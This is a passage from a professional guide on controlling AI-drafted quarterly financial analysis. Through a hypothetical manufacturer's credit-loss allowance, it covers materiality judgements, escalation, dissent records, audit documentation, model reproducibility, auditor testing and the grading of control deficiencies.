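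Fixed conditions limit people's discretion as well. On the evening before a filing, a controller has a strong incentive to treat a $1.15m difference as normal uncertainty. A limit that the company set in July, when nobody knew which figure it would affect, is harder to argue with. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, CFO of the finance software company Aptitude, says that controls "need to be built into the accounting process, not left to a prompt". This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits the test results, in which some prompts worked with one model and failed with another.

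A fixed list covers only the problems people anticipated when writing it, so the model's own requests for help are useful. For example, a model reading a long loan agreement might flag a clause with two plausible meanings, which no condition in the table would catch. The company should let such a request start an escalation but never cancel one, and reviewers shouldn't take the absence of requests as a good sign.

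A request also has to reach someone who can judge it. The FRC describes control points at which a person decides whether an AI agent may continue. These decisions can go wrong if the person doesn't understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or trusts the system too readily. A question about credit losses should go to a senior accountant rather than whoever is running the tool. The team should also count how many requests turn out to matter, because people will stop reading them if most are trivial.

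### Materiality by size and by nature

The main US guidance on judging an error is the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). The bulletin states that relying only on a percentage such as 5% "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". It gives the staff's views and isn't a formal rule, but companies still use it. Grant Thornton's *Evaluating and correcting financial statement errors* lists it as applicable guidance.

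The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small error material. The table applies most of them to the manufacturer's allowance:

| Circumstance | The $1.15m difference |
|---|---|
| The amount is an estimate, and how imprecise it is | An estimate, so some difference is normal |
| The error hides a change in earnings or another trend | Growth in operating income falls from 9.1% to 3.9% |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | Someone has to compare the corrected profit with the forecasts |
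| It turns a loss into a profit | No |
| It concerns an important part of the business | Possibly, if the late payers all buy from one division |
| It affects compliance with loan terms | The treasurer has to repeat the loan calculations |
| It increases managers' pay | Someone has to check the bonus terms |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | No sign of this |

The company has to consider each error separately and then all of them together. If the accountants had also missed $0.9m of costs because a supplier changed its billing, the two errors would overstate pre-tax income by $2.05m, or 9.3% of the quarter's figure. An error in the opposite direction wouldn't excuse either error. The SEC staff advise particular care before offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in an exact amount.

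Text can be misleading even when every amount in the financial statements is right. The draft's claim about freight doesn't misstate any balance, so a percentage test would show no error. But investors might expect freight costs to fall again soon and materials costs to stay high, so naming the wrong cause could change their view of next year's profit.

### How quarters relate to the full year

Under Topic 250 of the US accounting standards, which covers error corrections, a company must assess an error in a quarter against "the estimated income for the full fiscal year" and "the trend of earnings". If the correction is material to the quarter but not to either of these, the company must disclose it separately in the quarterly report.

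Topic 270, on interim reporting, will also list the same disclosure. According to RSM's *FASB issues amendments to interim reporting (ASC 270)* (2026), the new list takes effect for public companies in financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. For the manufacturer, that means the first quarter of 2028, unless it adopts the list early. The amendment is meant to collect existing requirements in one place, so a company shouldn't treat the disclosure as optional until then.

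Auditors may apply the full-year comparison narrowly, even though it seems to favour leaving small quarterly errors alone. KPMG's *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2025) treats the comparison as appropriate when a company corrects a prior-year error in a current quarter. An error that began in the current year must generally be immaterial to each affected quarter and to the quarterly earnings trend. This is one firm's interpretation, but a company audited by KPMG would find it hard to argue otherwise.

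### Is the $1.15m difference material?

The manufacturer hasn't filed its 10-Q yet, so it can still record the right allowance. Materiality matters only if someone proposes leaving the allowance at $3.2m.

That person could point out that $1.15m is only 1.3% of the $88.0m the company expects to earn before tax this year. The allowance is an estimate, and the SEC staff's bulletin cites the accounting principle that a larger difference may be immaterial when an amount is hard to measure precisely. If the auditors accept 3.0–4.0% as a reasonable range for the loss rate, they might count only $0.64m as an error, or 2.9% of the quarter's pre-tax income. Operating income would still be higher than last year after the correction.

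The case for treating the difference as material is that it equals 5.2% of the quarter's pre-tax income and has a much larger effect on the trend. In the recorded figures, operating income grows by 9.1%, the same rate as revenue, and the operating margin stays at 10.0%. After the correction, operating income grows by 3.9% and the margin falls to 9.5%, so an investor would see profits growing more slowly than sales. Even an error of only $0.64m would reduce operating income growth to 6.2%.

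The estimate's imprecision is also a weaker defence than it seems, because the schedule of overdue accounts is better evidence than last year's loss rate.

The case for materiality is stronger, mainly because of the trend and the fact that the problem arose in the current quarter. A reasonable accountant could still disagree, especially if October payments from overdue customers supported a lower rate. But correcting the allowance takes one journal entry, so the argument for leaving it alone is very weak. Public companies must keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", whether or not an error is material. According to the SEC staff's bulletin, failing to correct a known error is unlikely to be reasonable when correcting it involves little cost or delay.

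### Why the CFO has to see it either way

Deciding that the difference is immaterial is just as important as deciding to correct it, and the preparer shouldn't do either alone. The accountant who found the difference probably doesn't know the terms of the executives' bonuses or how close the company is to breaching a loan agreement. The CFO can get this information, sees the other uncorrected errors and will certify the report.

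Some evidence also suggests that managers are lenient when they judge their own errors. Acito, Burks and Johnson studied correspondence between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers considered the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings. They often argued that earnings had been abnormally low in the period, and the researchers found 17–26% of these claims suspect. The study covers only errors that came up in SEC comment letters, so it doesn't show how managers judge errors in general. The manufacturer couldn't argue that its earnings were abnormally low, because the quarter's $22.0m is exactly one-fourth of the expected annual income.

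The CFO may be biased too. In *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned companies not to let the prospect of lost executive pay, a lower share price or a lawsuit influence their judgement. If the CFO's bonus depends on operating income, or the CFO wants to leave a difference above $1.1m uncorrected, the disclosure committee should review the decision and the audit committee should know about it.

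### The decision on the allowance

In the worked example, the CFO chooses the 3.4% rate from the schedule. The extra expense lowers operating income to $22.85m and pre-tax income to $20.85m. Revenue, gross margin and days sales outstanding don't change when the reviewer repeats the recalculation, because none of them uses the allowance.

Someone also has to decide whether the increase is a change in estimate or the correction of an earlier error. If customers started paying more slowly in the third quarter, it is a change in estimate, and the manufacturer records the whole effect in that quarter and does not restate its earlier reports. Routine changes to an allowance normally have to be disclosed only if the effect is material. EY's *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2023) includes an example in which a company explains that collections have deteriorated and gives the effect on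 its income and earnings per share. The manufacturer should disclose the same information.

If the June schedule already showed the problem, part of the $1.15m may be an error in the second-quarter report. EY similarly warns about companies that review their overdue accounts too late. For the same reason, the manufacturer can't safely wait until the fourth quarter to raise the allowance. It already had the evidence when it closed the third quarter, so the later adjustment could be the correction of an error.

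### What each signature means

A signature next to the word "reviewed" doesn't show what the person checked. Each person should instead confirm something specific:

| Person | What the signature confirms |
|---|---|
| Accountant who recalculated the figures | Every figure matches the named version of the trial balances, and every difference has a recorded cause |
| Reviewer of the sources | Each cited record is current, supports its statement and doesn't conflict with the other records searched |
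| Manager responsible for a cost | The explanation is correct as far as the manager knows, and a document supports it |
| Senior accountant who reviewed the estimates | The method, data and assumptions are reasonable, and the reviewer considered the evidence against them |
| Author of the list of expected items | The draft covers each item, or someone has given a reason for leaving it out |
| Controller | Every escalation has an answer or is on the list of open items, and the final text is the version that people reviewed |
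| CFO | The CFO has read the analysis, the open items and any dissent, and has decided the matters that reached that level |

All the signatures apply to one version of the text. If someone changes a sentence afterwards, the people responsible for that sentence have to sign again. These internal signatures help the CFO prepare for the 10-Q certifications, but they don't transfer the CFO's responsibility to anyone else.

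### Recording dissent

People should be able to disagree without blocking the analysis or signing something they think is wrong. Suppose the credit manager believes that 3.0% is enough because two customers with old debts paid in October. The record could read:

- **Statement in dispute:** the allowance of $4.35m
- **Dissenting view:** $3.84m, based on a loss rate of 3.0%
- **Evidence:** bank receipts from two customers in October
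- **Amount at stake:** $0.51m
- **Decision:** the CFO keeps 3.4%, because most of the other customers in the oldest group still haven't paid

The credit manager writes the dissenting view and nobody else edits it. The CFO reads it before deciding and adds the reason for the decision. A disagreement over at least $1.1m should also go to the audit committee. Auditing standards for US public companies require audit teams to document disagreements about significant matters and how they resolved them, and a finance team can do the same.

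The dissent record may be empty even if some reviewers disagreed, because junior staff may be reluctant to contradict the CFO in writing. The controller should therefore ask each reviewer directly whether they would have chosen a different figure or wording.

### When the deadline arrives with items still open

The manufacturer's 10-Q is due on 9 November, but many companies publish an earnings release earlier. Last year's release contained the revenue figure that the company later had to correct. The team should base its escalation deadlines on the release date and settle the allowance before then.

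The company's options for an open item depend on where the item appears. The company can delete an unverified comment that no rule requires, but it can't delete the allowance, because the balance sheet needs an amount. If management knows that amount is wrong, careful wording doesn't make it right.

An unexplained cause is harder to handle. For the internal analysis, sentence 2 of the draft need only report that materials took a larger share of revenue, but the SEC's rules on management's discussion require the underlying reasons for material changes. If the purchasing department still hasn't explained the extra $2.4m of materials costs, the controller should take the question to the CFO several days before the filing. Nobody should use the model's most plausible explanation instead.

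If the company can't resolve an important item in time, it can file a notice of late filing on Form 12b-25 by 10 November. In the notice, it must explain why it couldn't file on time without unreasonable effort or expense. This allows five more calendar days. Since 14 November is a Saturday, the company would have until Monday, 16 November, and the SEC would treat a 10-Q filed by then as on time. The external auditors also have to finish their interim review before the company files.

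A notice of late filing can worry investors, so managers will be under pressure to close items quickly. They should not raise the tolerance or change a label from "unverified" to "sourced" to meet the deadline. The officers can't honestly certify a report that they know contains a material error, and a short delay does less damage than a later restatement.

### Reporting control weaknesses

After finding the error in the allowance, the company also has to ask why its normal procedures produced the wrong amount. A *significant deficiency* is a weakness in financial reporting controls that deserves the attention of the people who oversee them. A *material weakness* is more serious because it creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

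The officers must tell the auditors and the audit committee about both kinds, and about fraud of any size by people with a significant role in the controls. The company must also disclose material weaknesses to investors. Auditors who learn of an illegal act must make sure the audit committee knows about it unless the act is clearly inconsequential, even if its effect on the financial statements is immaterial.

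Munter points out that the actual error is only the starting point for judging how serious a weakness is. The company also has to consider how large the error could have been. With a loss rate of 4.0%, the allowance would have been short by $1.92m, or 8.7% of the quarter's pre-tax income. If a regular review comparing the allowance with the overdue accounts caught the problem, that review worked, although the first calculation still needs fixing. If someone noticed the difference by chance, the company probably has a weakness to report.

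The 10-Q must also disclose any change during the quarter that materially affected financial reporting controls, or is reasonably likely to. Replacing an accountant's review with a model's output might require disclosure, though using a model to draft comments probably doesn't by itself. The controller should ask the disclosure committee whether replacing the review must be disclosed before the change takes effect.

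### The corrected draft

The controller sends the CFO this version, together with the credit manager's dissent and the open question about materials costs:

1. "Revenue rose 9.1% to $240.0m, from $220.0m in the third quarter of 2025."
2. "Gross margin fell by 1.0 percentage point to 35.0%, because materials rose from 40.0% to 41.0% of revenue."
3. "Days sales outstanding were 49, using gross receivables at 30 September and the quarter's 92 days."
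4. "We estimate the allowance for credit losses at $4.35m, or 3.4% of gross receivables, using the schedule of overdue accounts at 30 September. Raising it from $3.2m reduced operating income by $1.15m to $22.85m."

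## The records external auditors need and how they test them

The signatures on the corrected draft show who approved it. External auditors also want to see what those people did, what they found and how much of their evidence came from the language model. The company has to keep more records when more of that evidence came from the model.

### Reliance and non-reliance

In COSO's journal-matching example, the company relies on AI if a manager approves the system's matches without further checks, but not if someone redoes all or a sample of them.

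A company that relies on AI has to meet the same standard of evidence as for any other financial reporting control. It documents the prompt, settings and model version, how it chose its samples, and how it resolved each exception. It also keeps enough evidence to show that the control is well designed and works. A company that doesn't rely on AI can keep proportionately less evidence. COSO calls its definition of reliance a working definition, based on recent industry discussions, so a company's auditors may define reliance differently.

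Sampling is the most debatable case. Suppose the manufacturer's system matches 5,000 entries in a quarter, and an accountant redoes 25 of the matches without finding an error. Under COSO's definition, the company isn't relying on AI, but an auditor could reasonably ask for as much evidence as if it were. The 25 clean results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, and the company has only the system's output for the other 4,975 entries.

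For the quarterly analysis, the required evidence grows roughly like this:

| How the manufacturer uses the draft | Reliance? | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The CFO reads it as background, and other controls look for errors in the accounts | No | The final text, and who wrote and approved it |
| The CFO's review is a control, and accountants first recalculate the figures and open the sources | No | The recalculation, the source checks, the differences and the approvals |
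| The CFO's review is a control, and the CFO decides from the draft alone which accounts to investigate | Yes | The prompt, settings and model version, tests of the model's accuracy, the reasons for any samples, and the outcome of each exception |

A company can move from the second row to the third without noticing. If accountants recalculate every figure but the model chose which changes to mention, the company is still relying on the model for completeness. The list of expected items written without the model prevents this, so it belongs in the record too.

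### What to keep

| Record | The manufacturer's file for the third quarter | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The request for the analysis and the standing instructions behind it | Whether someone told the model to ignore small items |
| Inputs | The four trial balances, with version numbers and checksums | Whether the model had complete and current data |
| Output | The first draft, including the 8.4% and the sentence about freight | What the reviewers had in front of them |
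| Model version and settings | The vendor's full version name, the temperature and the tools the model could use | Whether the company had tested this version |
| Sources | The cited passages as they stood on the day, including the superseded earnings release | Whether the evidence supports each statement |
| Differences found | Growth of 9.1% instead of 8.4%, caused by last year's uncorrected revenue | Whether the checks find errors, and whether anyone looked for the cause |
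| Reviewers' notes | The comparison of the allowance with the overdue accounts, and the credit manager's dissent | How the reviewers reached their conclusions |
| Approvals | Names, times and the version of the text that each person approved | Whether anyone changed the text after the review |

If a finance team deletes the first draft because it contains mistakes, an auditor can't tell from the corrected version how many errors the reviewers found.

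COSO describes the goal of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork", and a company should document more where an error would matter more. Deloitte advises management to agree early with the internal and external auditors on what counts as sufficient evidence. For the manufacturer, the best time is before the first quarter, because if the team doesn't save a prompt in April, nobody can recover it in January.

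SEC rules require management to keep evidence that reasonably supports its annual assessment of financial reporting controls. Auditors must keep their audit records for seven years, and a company can sensibly keep its own files for the same period. These files contain unpublished results, so only people who need them should have access.

### Why a second run may not reproduce the draft

An auditor can rerun an ordinary spreadsheet in February and get the same result as in October, but rerunning a language model often produces a different draft. The model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, and the FRC notes that the temperature setting affects how predictable the result is. Suppose, for simplicity, that each choice is independent. If each token in a 500-token draft had a 99.9% chance of matching the original, the whole draft would have a 61% chance of being identical.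 At 99% per token, the chance would be below 1%.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely token each time, which removes most of the variation between runs. It doesn't help if the vendor has since changed or withdrawn the model, or if someone has replaced a document that the model searched. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), companies reported that inconsistent output raised questions about whether auditors could audit it.

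A rerun may therefore produce the correct 9.1% even if the October draft had the wrong figure, or contain an error that wasn't in the draft the reviewers checked. The team should save the original output automatically, before anyone can edit it. Reruns are still useful for measuring how much the model's answers vary.

### How many companies have the documentation

BDO's *Beyond adoption* reports a 2026 survey of 200 finance leaders, 99% of whom said their company uses AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgement that the external auditor reviews. While 95% felt very or somewhat prepared to explain such output and provide evidence for it, only 49% had the documentation and processes to substantiate all of it.

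At least 46% of respondents therefore felt prepared without having complete documentation. Part of this gap may come from the wording, since respondents only had to feel "somewhat prepared" but needed "all" of the documentation. The 99% also includes companies where AI had only a minor role in a single estimate. BDO, an audit and advisory firm, could benefit from companies' doubts about their records. Still, respondents had little reason to understate their documentation, so the true share with complete records may well be below 49%.

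In the same survey, 86% worried that overreliance on AI could reduce human judgement, and nearly two-thirds thought AI could make audits more rigorous.

### How auditors test a review

The CFO's review of the quarterly analysis is what accountants call a management review control. It is harder to test than a bank reconciliation because most of the work is the reviewer's own thinking. PCAOB staff warned auditors in 2013 that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective.

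Auditors first ask how precise the review is, meaning how small an error it would detect. The answer depends on the level of detail, the reviewer's expectation and the difference that triggers an investigation. Suppose the manufacturer's CFO expects each cost to take the same share of revenue as last year and investigates differences above $1.1m. Before the correction to the allowance, the comparison looks like this:

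| Line | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | $96.0m | $98.4m | +$2.4m |
| Freight | $9.6m | $9.6m | None |
| Other cost of sales | $48.0m | $48.0m | None |
| Operating expenses | $62.4m | $60.0m | –$2.4m |
| Operating income | $24.0m | $24.0m | None |

A CFO who looked only at operating income would see nothing unusual, because the two $2.4m differences cancel out. Reviewing each line reveals both. The model's draft doesn't mention operating expenses, so a CFO who reviewed only the draft would miss the difference there.

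An auditor would also question the expectation. Salaries and rent don't rise automatically with sales, so operating expenses should probably grow more slowly than revenue. Last year's amount adjusted for pay rises and new staff might be a better basis. The $1.1m limit also has a weakness, because five errors of $1.0m in different accounts would each escape investigation but together exceed $4.4m, 5% of the expected full-year pre-tax income.

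The review also depends on complete and accurate data. If the model compiles the list of unusual changes, the auditor can calculate every change from the trial balances and see whether the model left any out.

Next, the auditor checks how exceptions were resolved. For the third quarter, the auditor would expect the CFO's file to contain questions about materials and operating expenses, the answers, and documents that support them. The auditor would want to know what the purchasing department said, which invoices confirmed it and whether the CFO would have noticed a poor answer, so a note such as "Discussed with purchasing" isn't enough.

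Auditors also look for other evidence of the review, such as comments on the draft, emails with follow-up questions and the resulting corrections. They may ask the CFO to explain one decision step by step, or repeat part of the review themselves. Results from planted-error tests would help, since few companies can otherwise show how often their reviewers find mistakes. A review that has changed nothing in eight quarters is hard to defend, especially if a language model drafted the text.

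### The rules on company data and electronic information

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, requires auditors who use information the company produced to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

To test the accuracy of the schedule of overdue accounts, an auditor could compare the amounts and due dates of invoices in the schedule with the originals. To test completeness, the auditor chooses sales from delivery records and looks for the unpaid ones in the schedule. The schedule's total must also match the ledger's $128.0m. A schedule that showed only one total for all overdue accounts could be accurate and complete, but it would not be detailed enough to support four different loss rates.

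Amendments to this standard cover electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditors, such as bank statements or customer orders. According to the PCAOB (2025), auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. They must also test either whether the company modified it or the controls over that process.

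A company that uses a language model to extract data from documents should give its auditors the original documents as well as the extracted data. Suppose the credit manager supports a lower loss rate with a spreadsheet of October payments that a model extracted from the bank's PDF statements. The extraction is a form of processing, and the model may have misread an amount or missed a page. The auditors' simplest test is to compare the spreadsheet with the PDFs.

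The amendments also cover "technology-assisted analysis", in which auditors use software to analyse electronic data, for example all of a year's sales rather than a sample. The main changes include emphasising controls over information technology and the need for sufficiently detailed data, and clarifying what counts as a test of details (Federal Register, 2024). The SEC approved the amendments on 20 August 2024 (*Order Granting Approval of Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing*, 2024).

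The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The manufacturer's financial year begins on 1 January, so its 2026 audit is the first under the new rules. For help with outside electronic information, auditors can also use the examples the PCAOB (2025) published on 1 October.

CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* points out that nothing in the amendments is specific to AI. It adds that audit firms have no formal safe harbour (a set of steps that would guarantee compliance). Firms assume that the existing standards allow AI if they validate it properly.

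### The annual audit and the quarterly review

Most of the tests above belong to the annual audit. AS 4105, the PCAOB's standard for interim reviews, requires much less for every part of the manufacturer's analysis:

| Subject | Quarterly review | Annual audit |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Compare it with earlier periods and ask about unusual changes | Examine contracts, invoices and deliveries, usually for a sample |
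| Higher materials costs | Ask management for the reason and consider whether it fits what the auditors know | Examine supplier invoices and the valuation of inventory |
| Allowance for credit losses | Ask why the rate changed | Test the method, data and assumptions, or develop a separate estimate |
| Controls | Ask about changes, without testing the controls | Test controls if the auditors rely on them or give an opinion on ICFR |

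In a quarterly review, auditors don't normally have to confirm management's answers with documents, though they investigate further if an answer seems wrong or inconsistent. This makes an AI-written explanation risky. If the auditors ask why the gross margin fell and the controller repeats the draft's sentence about freight, the model's guess becomes management's answer. A careful auditor would notice that freight was 4.0% of revenue in both years. But a false explanation that fitted the figures, such as a supplier's price rise that never happened, could easily go unnoticed.

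Auditors also read the narrative in the 10-Q to see whether it conflicts with the financial statements. They give no opinion on it in either the quarterly review or the annual audit.

### Why the auditors can't be the company's control

The company needs to check the draft thoroughly even though the auditors will also look at it. Their quarterly review is too limited to replace the company's own checks, and by the time of the annual audit, investors have already read three quarterly reports.

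The auditors' work also doesn't count as part of the company's internal control, so management has to base its assessment on its own procedures. Independence rules prevent auditors from doing management's job because they would then be auditing their own work. If auditors find a material error that the company's controls would have missed, PCAOB standards treat this as an indicator of a material weakness, even if the company corrects the error before filing. A company that leaves the checking to its auditors therefore risks an adverse opinion on its internal control if they find such an error.

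### PCAOB statements on AI in 2026

The PCAOB is paying more attention to AI, but its 2024 amendments included no AI-specific audit rules, and its 2026 statements have mostly been about priorities. Mondaq's *PCAOB requests public comment on strategic priorities in first open meeting* lists AI among the topics on which the board sought comments by 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of the responses put AI and private equity's growing role in accounting firms at the top of the agenda.

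Inspections may affect companies sooner than new rules do. Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE* reports that Christine Gunia of the PCAOB said inspectors would continue to focus on AI in 2026 and that "the human element cannot be removed". Inspectors often meet with the larger audit firms to learn how the firms, and sometimes the companies they audit, use AI. An auditor who expects such questions will probably pass them on to the CFO. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports the view of the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, that AI will strengthen accounting, although it can do only part of an auditor's job.

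QC 1000, a new PCAOB standard on audit firms' quality control, takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026). The standard covers a firm's whole system of quality control, including the technology its staff use.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued more specific advice in October. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirect use, where AI output from another department feeds into the accounts. The AICPA sets standards for audits of private companies, so its advice doesn't bind the manufacturer's auditors, but they are likely to ask similar questions. The manufacturer could answer most of them with an up-to-date list of its AI tools and their uses.

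### How auditors use AI on the same analysis

The manufacturer's auditors may run their own AI tool on the trial balances and the quarterly analysis, for example to find unusual changes or suggest questions for management. In 2024, the firms that PCAOB staff spoke to used generative AI mostly for research and administration, and some banned it from audit procedures. The firms expected supervisors to review AI-assisted work as carefully as other work. The person who used the tool remained responsible for the results and for documenting the work.

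The FRC's guidance assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising board minutes wouldn't cover the analysis of margins. To certify a tool, the firm usually evaluates its inputs, such as prompts and information sources, then reviews its design, and finally tests its output. Vendors rarely disclose what data they trained a model on, so output tests matter more than they do for other software. The tests should cover normal cases, extreme cases, a wide variety of companies and known faults such as overconfidence.

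The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find a material misstatement. For instance, a tool that reads every contract, but less reliably than a person would, could still be better than a person who reads only 25. But the firm must not overstate what the results prove about any single contract.

In the FRC's example of board minutes, the audit file records the auditor's use of an AI tool, how the tool's output influenced further work, and what the auditor concluded. The firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally, so audit teams don't have to copy the same material into hundreds of files.

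Another of the FRC's examples shows why the auditor still has to review the result. A tool looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises the ones it finds. Its output is correct, but the auditor mistakes it for a summary of the whole contracts, never looks for other obligations, and reaches a wrong conclusion.

In the other, a tool evaluates each control separately and then combines the results into an overall rating. Its instructions don't include a check for weaknesses that several controls share, so the rating may be too high. For example, the manufacturer's recalculation and its search for unusual entries both depend on the trial balances. Each could pass when evaluated separately, even though neither would work if an account were missing from those balances.

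International guidance is at an earlier stage. The IAASB published the first of four guides on AI tools in November 2026, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The guides explain existing quality standards without adding requirements. The guide on how audit teams use and oversee these tools is due in 2027. In August, the board also proposed changes to three standards, including a new definition of audit evidence for the digital environment.

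### When both sides use similar models

The company and its auditors may use the same model, or two models that tend to make the same mistakes. If the company's model wrongly attributes the lower margin to freight, the auditors' model may fail to flag the error for the same reasons.

The risk is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose each side's check misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, both sides miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of errors. If the misses have a correlation of 0.4, close to what one earlier test found between leading models from different companies, the share is

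0.2² + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.4%.

That is more than two and a half times as many. The 20% is an assumption, and the correlation comes from a different task, so the result only illustrates the effect.

Auditors gain more independence by checking the original evidence than by using a different AI vendor from the company's, though that might help a little. They should form their expectation of the margin before giving their AI tool the company's explanation, and use invoices and bank statements that no model has processed. The company can help by telling the auditors which model wrote the draft. If the auditors use the same model, they should do more of the work on causes and estimates by hand.

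### Retesting after a model changes

With ordinary software, auditors can sometimes test an automated control once and rely on the result in later years, if they have evidence that the program hasn't changed. This is hard to do with a language model, because the vendor may update it and the same version can give different answers.

In one of COSO's cases, a vendor updated the software that converted scanned contracts into text for the legal team's tool, and the results got worse. The team noticed through its quarterly monitoring and returned to the old version within 24 hours, which it could do because it had kept the option of going back. But because the monitoring was quarterly, the fault could have gone unnoticed for weeks.

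Testing an update before it goes live is safer. In another COSO example, a company that retrains its expense-monitoring model must compare the new version with the old one side by side, and the control's owner and the reviewers must approve the change. The FRC lists further reasons to certify a tool again, including a materially different use, performance problems, new standards and the passage of time.

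The manufacturer could handle a model update in this way:

1. Fix the model version in the settings, if the vendor allows it, and ask for notice before the vendor withdraws it.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same past quarters, using the same prompt.
3. Count the errors of each kind, and read every statement on which the versions differ.
4. Have someone other than the tool's owner approve the change, and save the results.
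5. Return to the full review for the next quarter.

In a small test, chance alone can make a new version look better or worse than the old one. Suppose the new version gets six statements wrong that the old one got right, and two right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time. The team therefore needs either to test on many past statements or to adopt a cautious rule, such as rejecting any version that makes a new kind of serious error.

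The auditors will want to see the date, approval and test results for each change to the model. After a change in August, the first two quarterly analyses are evidence only about the old version. A quarterly control runs only four times a year, so the company should avoid changing the model in the second half unless it has to.

### How to grade a failed control

A control is deficient if it is poorly designed or if people don't carry it out as designed. A rule that sends only low-confidence statements to a reviewer has a design deficiency, because it misses errors in high-confidence statements. If a reviewer signs without opening the sources, the deficiency is in the control's operation.

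The grade depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, whether or not one has happened. It covers quarterly as well as annual statements, so a company can't measure the possible error only against full-year income.

For the manufacturer, the grading might look like this:

| Failure | Possible consequence | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer of the sources kept no notes, but the other checks have full records | Small, because the other checks would probably reveal a large error | Deficiency |
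| The vendor updated the model in August and nobody retested it, but accountants recalculated every figure and opened the sources as usual | More errors in the draft, most of which those checks should catch | Deficiency |
| For several quarters, nobody compared the allowance with the overdue accounts | An allowance $1.92m too low at a loss rate of 4.0%, or 8.7% of the quarter's pre-tax income | Significant deficiency or material weakness |
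| The CFO investigated only the accounts that the model mentioned | An error of any size in an account that the model left out | Material weakness, unless another control would find such errors |

Other controls can lower the grade if they are precise enough to catch a material misstatement and the company can show that they worked. In the second row, the recalculation does this for figures but not for an omitted charge. The company also has to consider related deficiencies together. A missing retest and a missing source check may each be minor, but if both happen in the same quarter, few controls remain to catch an invented explanation.

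COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change for AI, because the output always varies. Companies could set acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leaks and other qualities instead of using a single pass-or-fail test. Such ranges are sensible for monitoring a model, but they don't change the legal grading of control failures. A model that stays within a 2% error limit can still leave a material weakness if the remaining errors are large and nobody else would catch them.

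The team should then look for the cause, because a bad prompt, poor data and an untested update need different remedies. COSO recommends a log of each problem, its cause, the correction and the result of a later test. Without the test result, an auditor has no evidence that the correction worked.

A single material weakness at the end of the financial year prevents management from concluding that its financial reporting controls are effective. If the auditors give an opinion on those controls, it will be adverse. The company can avoid both outcomes by correcting the problem before the year ends, but it needs enough time to show that the new procedure works. If the manufacturer changes its quarterly review in November, it will have only the fourth-quarter analysis as evidence.

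Some failures affect only the narrative. If the false sentence about freight had reached the 10-Q, it would have been a failure of disclosure controls, and there is no official scale for grading such failures from deficiency to material weakness. The CEO and CFO have to state in each quarterly report whether those controls are effective, and an unchecked AI explanation in the filing would make it hard for them to conclude that they are.
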